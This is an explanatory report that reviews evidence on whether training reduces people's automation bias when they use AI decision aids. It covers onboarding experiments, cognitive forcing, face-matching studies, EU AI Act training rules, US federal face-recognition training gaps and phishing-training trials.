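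Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software write the rules. "Onboarding" is training that people take before they start using a tool. The method has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and have people do them first alone and then with the AI. This shows who does better on each case and how much people already rely on the AI.
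2. Convert each case into a list of numbers, using another AI model, so that similar cases have similar numbers. One can picture the cases as points on a map.
3. Search the map for regions where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habits. Each region has a centre and a radius and comes with one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". The software can reject regions that are too small or too large, or in which too few cases favour the same rule.
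4. Describe each region in words. A language model receives descriptions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and summarises the difference. The software then looks for an outside case that fits the summary and an inside case that doesn't, and the language model revises its summary to deal with them.
5. Teach the regions one at a time. The trainee tries a case with the AI's answer on view, finds out who was right, and then sees the rule, the description and more cases from the region. At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

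The third step measures the value of a region by its gain:

gain = errors with people's current habits − errors if they follow the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 pictures of empty highways at night. If people get 30 of them wrong and the AI gets 10 wrong, the rule "use the AI" has a gain of 20 correct answers. The software picks the region with the largest gain it can find, then searches for the next one, assuming people will follow the first rule. Because the search targets people's mistaken habits, it may skip a weakness of the AI that people already allow for.

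The fourth step matters because a vague description would send people to the wrong cases. In one example, the first summary described a highway at night in varied weather. The software then found a similar picture from outside the region, showing a city street full of cars, and the revised summary eventually specified a clear, uncongested highway.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people recruited online in each group. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on various subjects with help from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The table shows the share of correct answers.

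| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and the trained people did better than either the AI or a person alone. The untrained group had also read a card with general facts about the AI, including its accuracy on different kinds of picture, but they did no better than people working alone. The lessons therefore provided a benefit beyond that of the card.

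However, when the software also displayed its rules during the test, the same trained people scored only 79.9%, which was not reliably better than having no lessons. Another group scored 80.4% after simpler lessons, which used examples chosen by an older method and had no descriptions. The gap between the two kinds of lesson is small enough to be due to chance, so practice with feedback may explain some of the improvement.

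Trained people chose the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for untrained people, so they may have improved partly by accepting more good advice. The main results don't show whether they also caught more of the AI's mistakes, because they give only overall accuracy and don't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest people had less to learn because the AI was so much better than they were and its explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain. If so, this kind of training is most useful where people and the tool are about equally good but fail on different cases.

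### Almost nobody tests people weeks later

In these comparisons of trained and untrained people, the longest delay between training and testing was two days, after the French workshop. In Estonia and in both of Mozannar's experiments, people took the test in the same session as the lesson. None of the researchers repeated the training. No published trial appears to have given users of a current AI tool a refresher and then measured their errors weeks or months later.

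Even studies of AI assistance without any training seldom follow people's behaviour over time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring a "habituation effect", the difference between how well people do with a tool they have used on every earlier case and how well they would do if they were seeing it for the first time. A refresher against complacency assumes that this effect is harmful, but an employer can't know whether it is without measuring it.

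One of the few studies to follow people over several weeks suggests that using an AI does not by itself teach them to manage without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged whether items were true or fake before, during and after conversations with a chatbot, at the start and again after two and four weeks. They were much more accurate with the chatbot's help, but their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations fell by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next, and their accuracy before the conversations fell by 3.5 points. Tiredness may explain some of this. The chatbot was used to correct people's beliefs rather than to train them, so the result is weak evidence about courses with practice and feedback.

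### Courses that researchers recommend but have not tested

Papers that report errors with AI often recommend education, but none of the four described here tested a course. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI could lead to clinically important mistakes, and recommends teaching young pathologists about its limits early. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for detecting collapsed lungs, recommends that junior doctors use it with training and oversight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls for educating practitioners, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes teaching users what AI can and can't do.

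Studies of whether people who know more about AI use it better have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no link between computer science students' self-rated knowledge of AI and how they relied on its advice. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

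*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) may help reconcile these findings. In its survey, AI literacy predicted how critically students used AI but not how much they used it. The paper recommends courses that teach students to use AI more critically, without expecting them to use it less. But neither a survey nor comparisons of senior and junior doctors can show that such courses would work.

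### What happens to the lessons when the tool changes

Knowledge of an AI tool's mistakes can go out of date if the developer replaces the model, whereas colonoscopists who learn what an adenoma looks like can use that knowledge for decades. The two trials with Pakistani physicians used ChatGPT-4o and then ChatGPT-5.1. A physician who had memorised the first model's typical errors would not have known whether the second still made them.

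Training can cause errors if it isn't updated when the tool changes. Suppose staff judge 100 difficult cases of one type and get 80 right on their own, while the tool gets 60 right. Staff who accept all the tool's advice will make 40 errors, and teaching them to ignore it on these cases cuts that to 20. If a new version of the tool gets 95 right, staff who still ignore it will make 20 errors instead of the five they would make by accepting its advice. An update can also introduce new errors on cases where staff have learned to trust the tool, and a refresher that repeated outdated material would strengthen that misplaced trust.

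Researchers have mostly set aside the problem of AI tools that change over time. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) note that users must update their understanding of an AI whenever it changes, but they kept the AI fixed in their experiment. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial, and acknowledge that many language models don't meet this assumption.

Automated onboarding could make new lessons cheaper to produce. If the task has not changed, a developer could reuse people's unaided answers from the first step of Mozannar's method, run the new model on the same cases and search for regions again. People's habits might differ with the new version, so some of them would have to try it before the software could identify which habits to correct. Staff would also have to unlearn the old rules, and none of these studies has tested how easily they can.

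General habits, such as opening the original evidence before accepting an answer, should be more likely to remain useful after a tool is updated than a list of its weak spots. But the short general lesson in Estonia did not improve students' choices, while the specific lessons on traffic lights produced at least some gain. Specific training, which looked more useful at first in these examples, may therefore need replacing sooner.

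A tool's pattern of errors can also change without an update. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can become less accurate as hospitals change their record-keeping, treatments or monitoring equipment, or begin to see different patients. This is called model drift. Because there is no new release to prompt a new course, a hospital would have to keep comparing the tool's predictions with patients' outcomes, and check last year's lessons against those results before teaching them again.

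## Does training work better than changing the tool, the workflow or the staff?

An employer who has to rewrite a course after every software update might consider spending the money on something else. The developer could make the tool more accurate or change how it presents its advice. Managers could have staff form their own opinion before seeing the advice, or hire people who are better at the task. Researchers have studied all of these measures but have seldom compared any of them with training in the same experiment.

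### Training and other measures side by side

In Skitka's flight simulation, still one of the fairest comparisons, explaining automation bias to students cut their commission errors by about a third. Neither displaying the word "Verify" on the screen nor adding a second crew member made a difference.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared written instructions with a change to the tool's display. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played the part of a personnel manager. They had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants for a job, and then did the same for a second job. A dashboard, supposedly run by AI, rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

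Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they must check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to check the ratings, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Within each group, some people saw a single percentage for each applicant on the overview page, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The table shows how many of their five choices were correct.

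| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description only | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |
| Single percentage on display | 4.17 | 4.26 |
| Three ratings on display | 4.28 | 4.43 |

None of these differences was reliable. The task was easy, which left little room for anything to improve performance. Participants also had no practice or feedback, so the study tested a warning rather than a proper training course.

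The warning made people check more, but often in the wrong place. For the first job, people who had read it opened about 15 pages of detail on applicants' qualifications, compared with eight in the group given the basic description. For the second job, the only reliable increase was in reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal the dashboard's mistakes. People who had read the warning also thought they had chosen better than the others did, as was true of the staff who took the half-day course on faces. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings and less condensed displays to improve decisions, but their results don't show that either did.

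In the second trial with Pakistani physicians, on-screen cues added some benefit beyond training, but the trial had no untrained group, so its results can't show whether the cues or the training helped more.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Some workflows show people the system's advice only after they commit to an answer, ask for the advice or wait. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements.

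In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The results for these three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably, so the table combines them.

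| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people in the forcing groups must have done worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives them about 67% accuracy on those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

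People also found the forcing versions more complex to use. The more someone liked or trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an employer who lets staff choose their favourite design may get the least safe one. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce trust. With a 30-second wait for each candidate list, a passport reviewer who checks 60 lists a day would spend half an hour a day waiting. That is about 110 hours a year, compared with about 17 for the airport screeners' weekly image training.

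Other results are mostly favourable, with exceptions. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects, but describe the research on improving reliance as mixed overall. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people relied less on incorrect suggestions when the tool explained them only in part, leaving some of the thinking to the user. However, *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that forcing helps most when people enjoy effortful thinking, so the staff who most need prompting to think may benefit least.

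### Three experiments on face matching

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested similar ideas on a task much closer to police and passport work. They ran three experiments and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. Members of the public in Germany decided whether each pair of photographs showed the same man. A real algorithm had judged every pair and was right on 92.5% of them. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

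In the first experiment, 80 people saw the algorithm's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it only 26.5% of the time. They tended to follow the answers they asked for, probably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the algorithm's mistakes but also missed many of its correct answers. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

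In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the algorithm's answer and could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it for about one pair in eight, apparently when they already doubted the answer, and then agreed with the algorithm less often. Agreeing less often made them less accurate when the algorithm was right and did not reliably help when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the algorithm's answer in view. For other pairs, they first decided alone, saw the algorithm's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. The table breaks down the errors as a share of all decisions.

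| | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong answer after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the algorithm's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Deciding before seeing the algorithm's answer more than halved the number of times people saw a wrong answer and accepted it. But in about a quarter of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, people had already made the same mistake on their own, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Counting those cases, people ended up with the algorithm's wrong answer more often than when they saw it from the start (2.82% against 2.12%).

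Seeing the algorithm disagree also did some harm. When the algorithm was wrong, people's first answers were right 74% of the time, but they abandoned about one in six of those correct answers after seeing its answer. They ended up right on about 62% of these pairs, compared with about 72% when they saw the algorithm's answer from the start. The difference was statistically significant, but the figures are imprecise because each person saw only three such pairs under each arrangement.

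The small drop in total errors came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, and it could be due to chance. Participants who decided first were 93.17% accurate, barely better than the algorithm alone. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and that neither arrangement is best for every job. The third experiment does not fit that summary well, because underreliance fell and participants accepted more wrong answers. None of the three experiments included a trained group, and the participants did not check faces for a living.

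### Changing the tool

The most direct change is to reduce the tool's errors. Suppose it gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases and staff accept 60% of that advice, making 30 commission errors. A course as effective as Skitka's explanation would reduce these to 20. Halving the tool's errors would reduce them to 15 if staff kept checking as before. Staff might check a more reliable tool less, but even if they accepted all its advice, they would make 25 commission errors, fewer than the original 30.

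Most employers buy their software and can't make it more accurate, but they may be able to choose how much of the work it does. People would plausibly stay more alert if it did less. Manzey and colleagues tested this with the three versions of their spacecraft aid, which ranged from only diagnosing faults to also carrying out the repairs. Each version gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one.

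Six of 14 students accepted the wrong diagnosis from the simplest version, seven of 14 from the version that recommended repairs, and five of 14 from the most automated one. A comparison of groups this small could miss a moderate difference, but there is no sign here that less automation protects people. Students also dealt with faults faster with the most automated aid, in about 21 seconds compared with 28.

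The degree of automation did affect manual skill. Everyone worked without the aid for the last 40 minutes. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen level steadier than they had at the start, while those whose aid had made the repairs kept it slightly less steady. No group became worse at diagnosing faults. A less automated tool may therefore reduce the need for refreshers in manual control, but not the need for training in handling wrong advice.

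In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite, by contrast, wrong recommendations for dealing with ice on the aircraft harmed pilots' decisions more than wrong statements about where the ice was. The results may differ because the tasks did. In the spacecraft experiment, even the simplest aid named the fault, so every student received a ready-made conclusion.

Changing only how a tool words its advice can matter too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged a feature of the case and left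 the choice to them, their decisions stayed unbiased. No training course in the experiments on automation bias removed an effect so completely. However, advice that is easy to disregard may also help people less when it is good.

Adding information to the screen has worked less well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of its correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice with one display, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another. They accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice with the second display, and richer displays did not help them tell good advice from bad. About two-thirds of the advice people overrode in the experiment was correct.

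In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed more correct advice and less wrong advice after the AI began asking them questions to make them reflect. Showing them the AI's past performance did not stop them from following wrong advice, and may have encouraged them to do so. Displays can also affect how much expertise helps. Chen and colleagues found that tutors overrelied less than members of the public with most displays, but not when the AI showed only its label and a written explanation.

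### Choosing people and combining their judgements

Some people are far better at a task than their colleagues, and tests can help to find them, as the Berlin police study suggests for faces. How much an employer gains from selection depends on how well the test predicts performance at work:

expected gain = correlation between test and work × average test score of those chosen

The top tenth of applicants would score, on average, about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the correlation between test scores and job performance were 0.5, they would perform about 0.9 standard deviations better than the average applicant at work, and if it were 0.3, about 0.5. Three months of X-Ray Tutor put screeners about one standard deviation ahead of colleagues on other programs, while the half-day course on faces produced no measurable improvement. Selection therefore looks more promising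 than existing courses for comparing faces, but less so for reading X-rays, where training works well.

In this example, selection requires about ten applicants for each post, and it doesn't help with current staff unless the employer can move them to other work. A test of unaided ability also doesn't show whether someone will look at the evidence when a tool has already given an answer.

Employers can also combine the judgements of several people. If each person rates how likely two faces are to match, the average rating is usually more accurate than one person's, because some of their mistakes cancel out. For *n* equally able people whose errors have a correlation of *r*:

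combined d′ = d′ × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r))

The table applies this to people with a d′ of 1.4, when half of the pairs are matches.

| People | Correct if their errors are unrelated | Correct if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 79% |
| 4 | 92% | 81% |

Four people whose errors were unrelated would together do as well as one person with twice their sensitivity, and no face-training course has come close to doubling sensitivity. Real errors are partly related because some pairs of faces mislead almost everyone, and they will be more closely related if everyone sees the same wrong advice first. The supervisor's approval in the Detroit case was therefore not an independent judgement.

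Kokje and colleagues cite two studies in which merging people's similarity ratings with an algorithm's gave better results than either alone. In one of them, by Phillips and others in 2018, merging one facial examiner's ratings with the algorithm's produced perfect accuracy on that test. A formula combined the ratings, so the examiner did not have to decide whether to trust the machine. This avoids automation bias in the judgement itself, but each case still takes an examiner's time, and someone still has to decide what to do with the result.

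### The case for training

Employers can train staff to use any tool, including one they can't change. Detroit's police, for example, could teach detectives what a candidate list means even though they could not redesign the state's matching system. Training can also take little time and money. Skitka's explanation took a few minutes, whereas a second reader adds another salary, and a forced delay slows down every case, including the great majority in which the tool is right.

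Safeguards also depend on people using them properly. Someone who has to enter a first answer before seeing the AI's can click anything to reveal it. When advice is available on request, people have to recognise when to ask, and participants in the face-matching experiments often failed to ask when the algorithm could have corrected them. Requiring a first answer also doesn't catch mistakes that the person and the tool both make. To catch those, the person has to get better at the task, through training if it works, or the employer has to find someone more skilled.

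It is less clear that people can learn to make themselves stop and reconsider their first impression. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results from teaching clinicians these "forcing strategies", in studies that did not involve AI. In a randomised trial, mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after learning about common errors of thinking and how to counter them. In another study, medical students made as many errors after learning forcing strategies as before.

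### The case against relying on it

The effects of training can fade, and nobody has measured how long people keep checking automated advice after a course. A change to the software applies to every case and doesn't depend on what people remember from the course, though its effect may also fade because people can stop noticing a prompt they see all day.

Training also doesn't reduce the workload that competes with checking. Operators who have two minutes for a five-minute check will have to skip part of it, even if they remember the whole course. Giving them fewer cases or more time would address the cause, but none of these experiments compared either change with training.

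Incentives may matter just as much. If an employer judges people by how many cases they finish, careful checking counts against them, whatever the instructor told them. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In their own study, reminding students of legal responsibility had no such effect, perhaps because the students had nothing to lose by choosing badly. If people change their behaviour only when they face real consequences, an annual reminder that they are responsible will do little.

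None of the experiments on forcing included a group that took a course instead, and the students in the spacecraft experiment all had the same training. An employer therefore can't tell from them whether an hour of failure exposure would prevent more errors than a rule that staff must decide first, or whether the two would work better together. A course might also prevent more errors in the first week and the rule more by the end of the year, but these experiments lasted at most a few days, which is too short to detect that change.

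## Do laws and agency rules require refresher training?

Some laws and agency rules require training for people who work with decision-support systems, but as of December 2026 few require a refresher. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to teach their staff about AI but doesn't specify how often. US federal agencies that run facial recognition searches have mostly added a course that staff must take before they start. Aviation rules go much further, setting how often training must be repeated and requiring pilots and airport screeners to demonstrate their skills.

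### AI literacy in the European Union

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use them at work. Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The article has applied since February 2025 to nearly every workplace that uses AI, including a company whose staff write advertisements with ChatGPT.

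The original wording required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

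The European Union explains in the preamble that a strict duty would not have suited every organisation and would have burdened small companies in particular. The preamble also describes AI literacy as something people should keep developing throughout their lives. This is the closest the law comes to mentioning refresher training, and a preamble is not legally binding.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, states that employers don't have to measure what their staff know and that an internal record of training is enough, without a certificate. The Commission does expect staff to understand what AI is, which systems their organisation uses and what the risks are, and it warns that simply asking them to read a system's instructions may be ineffective. These answers are older than the amendment, but Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, writes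 that the Commission updated them in July 2026 and still asks for no certificate. Clemens, who runs a company for freelancers, advises them to keep a one-page note on their use of AI and review it every year, though the law doesn't require a yearly review.

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. According to the European Commission, a penalty is more likely if someone can show that a lack of training led to an incident. This gives employers a good reason to record attendance but little reason to check whether the training worked.

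A course could plausibly satisfy Article 4 without improving anyone's decisions. The short lesson for Estonian students covered material like what the Commission recommends, but it did not help them choose which advice to reject. In a 2026 policy brief, the think tank interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. The brief argues that workers need different knowledge depending on their role, and that there must be a way to measure that knowledge.

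### Oversight of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many tools for identifying people or choosing job applicants. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page is mainly about providers, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

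Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Awareness is a modest aim, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced only their commission errors. A provider might try to meet the requirement with just a line in the manual or a reminder on the screen.

Providers also cannot control how many cases an operator must finish in an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning, but not whether an operator remembered it when busy.

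According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The article doesn't specify what training is necessary or when people need it again. An employer whose software had changed since the last course might struggle to argue that staff still had the necessary training, so Article 26 could lead to refreshers after major updates.

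Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed both until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as face recognition, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws, such as many medical devices. The European Union cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

Some operators will wait even longer, because the rules cover a system already in use when they begin to apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A police force that keeps its present matching system could therefore go more than three and a half years from now without the training that Article 26 requires.

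### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people, usually from a distance, by comparing them with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. If "separately" means that the second person doesn't know what the first decided, the rule would prevent approvals like the one the supervisor gave in the Detroit case.

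Some of the bodies most likely to search for faces may be exempt from this rule, though. The European Commission's text allows EU or national law to exempt law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum authorities if the requirement would be disproportionate.

Article 26 also bars police who use such a system on recorded images from making a decision that has harmful legal effects for someone based on the system's output alone. They must document each search and send the authorities annual reports on its use. The European Commission's text does not require those reports to include how often operators accepted a wrong match.

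### Federal agents who searched without training

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many agents had used face recognition services without any training. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers seven law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration, that used commercial and nonprofit services between October 2019 and March 2022.

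All seven agencies began using facial recognition services without requiring training. The six with usable records ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. FEDagent's *Training Gaps in Facial Recognition Tech Leaves Federal Agents Vulnerable* reports that by April 2023, only Homeland Security Investigations and the US Marshals Service required training. The FBI had told its ethics and privacy officials that certain staff had to take training before using one of the services, but it only recommended the training. Of the 196 staff who used that service, 10 had completed it.

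These figures show how few people had training, but they don't measure their mistakes. GAO examined policies and training records and interviewed officials, but did not compare matches made by trained and untrained staff.

The agencies accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed seven, including all those about training, and the three still open are about privacy.

- **FBI:** a policy from December 2023 requires training for staff who use face recognition services. The training must follow guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes standards for comparing faces.
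- **Homeland Security Investigations:** since June 2024, only trained staff can get an account with Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches. The agency reviews the accounts every year.
- **Customs and Border Protection:** the agency let its two services expire and told staff to stop using them. It also created a compulsory online course for anyone who plans to use such a service in future.

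The yearly review at Homeland Security Investigations only confirms that account holders have taken the course. Someone who completed it in 2024 could pass every later review without any refresher training.

GAO had asked Customs and Border Protection to assess whether training would benefit its staff, and closed the recommendation after the agency introduced a course. GAO did not mention any test of whether the course helped when it explained the closure. The course includes techniques for analysing facial features, which professional courses have long taught with little or no measurable gain in accuracy.

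### Training after a wrongful arrest

Lawsuits have also led to training rules. Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit requires training on face recognition and bars police from arresting anyone without independent evidence.

The arrest rule can protect people even if the training has no effect. A detective who is convinced by a match still has to find other evidence, and a supervisor can check the file for it. The supervisor also has to check that the evidence is independent of the match, unlike the photo line-up in Williams's case.

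Detectives still have to know such a rule and follow it, as the detective in the Kentucky lawsuit allegedly failed to do. Police can't apply a new rule until someone explains it to them, so they need initial training. It is less clear whether they need a refresher every year, because a detective who ignores a rule may still remember it.

### Why aviation rules are stricter

| Rule | Fixed interval | Test of the person |
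|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No |
| EU rules for airport screeners | At least six hours every six months | Yes, on X-ray images |
| Airline pilots' simulator checks | Typically once or twice a year | Yes, by an examiner |

Aviation rules also require pilots and screeners who perform badly to retrain. The AI Act has no comparable requirement for overseers who keep accepting wrong advice, so their employer decides whether to act.

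The AI Act sets no interval for refresher training partly because it covers so many jobs. A single interval could hardly suit both a copywriter who uses a chatbot and an officer who checks faces at a border. Regulators could set one for a narrow group, such as police face analysts, as the EU already does for screeners. But they would have to guess its length, because nobody has measured how long operators keep checking a tool's advice after a course.

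A rule requiring operators to take a test would be easier to defend than one requiring refresher training at fixed intervals. Regulators would not need to know how quickly people generally forget, because the results would show who had fallen below the standard. They would still have to decide how often to give the test, but a test on real cases takes less time than a course and also provides some practice.

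### Attendance, test results and errors at work

An attendance record shows that someone attended or logged in. An agency can use such records to show that it followed its own policy, which the FBI could not have done in 2023. But they don't measure improvement, and screeners who used one conventional X-ray program apparently did not improve.

Passing a test is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on what the test contains. Someone can define automation bias correctly in a quiz and then accept the next wrong recommendation. A test on realistic cases shows that the person could do the task that day, under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of performance weeks later, as the naval warfare game showed. A face-matching test that omits the software's answer leaves out the influence that leads to commission errors.

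Errors at work matter most to the people the decisions affect, and a training record may not reflect those errors. The screeners who missed prohibited items in covert tests were subject to the EU's training rules.

A fall in errors would not prove that the training caused it, because other rules or the software may have changed at the same time. An agency needs to separate these causes if it is deciding whether to pay for the course again or spend the money elsewhere, but it may not need to if it only wants to know whether its decisions are safe.

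None of the AI rules described here requires organisations to measure their operators' errors. Article 26 will require deployers to report serious incidents, but they can report only the mistakes that someone discovers. If an analyst wrongly rejects a photograph of the culprit, for example, there is no incident to report.

### Why require training before anyone knows that it works?

Regulators mostly justify training by pointing to the risks. At a US Commission on Civil Rights hearing, GAO said that face recognition can misidentify people and that staff lacked training in how it works, which photographs are suitable and how to interpret the results, according to FEDweek. The European Union regards education and training as crucial for informed decisions about using AI. Both GAO and the EU assume that people who understand a tool will use it better, which is reasonable, but experimental support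 for it is mixed.

There are good reasons not to wait for proof that training works. A trial could take years, and federal agents made tens of thousands of searches in less time than that. A short course is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful arrest. Some of the content needs no trial to justify it, because agents have to know that a candidate list always contains mostly wrong people and that a match alone isn't grounds for an arrest.

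These reasons mainly support a first course. They give much less support for repeating the same material every year to people who already know it, and less still for treating a completed course as proof that the operator will catch the system's errors. Training can even create false confidence, as the half-day course on faces did.

Requiring training for everyone at once makes its effect harder to measure, as it has in aviation. The EU does not yet have this problem with high-risk AI, because Article 26 of the AI Act will not apply for at least another year.

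## How could an organisation find out whether its refresher training works?

To find out whether a refresher reduces errors, an organisation has to test people some months after they took it, on cases whose answers it knows, and compare their errors with those of similar people who did not take it. Computer security researchers have come closest to doing this, with training against phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password.

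*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital group. Each month for eight months, the hospital group sent every employee a fake phishing email during ordinary work. Employees who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, if they were in the randomly chosen control group, an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

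The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Without a control group, a manager who happened to send the holiday email first and the password email last would have thought the training was highly effective.

The hospital group also required an ordinary yearly refresher course in security. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Employees were not randomly assigned course dates, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group.

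A similar trial would suit a team that reviews automated matches, such as passport staff or police analysts.

### Measures that mislead

Feedback forms are the cheapest measure and probably the worst, since trainees on face-matching courses believed they had improved when they had not.

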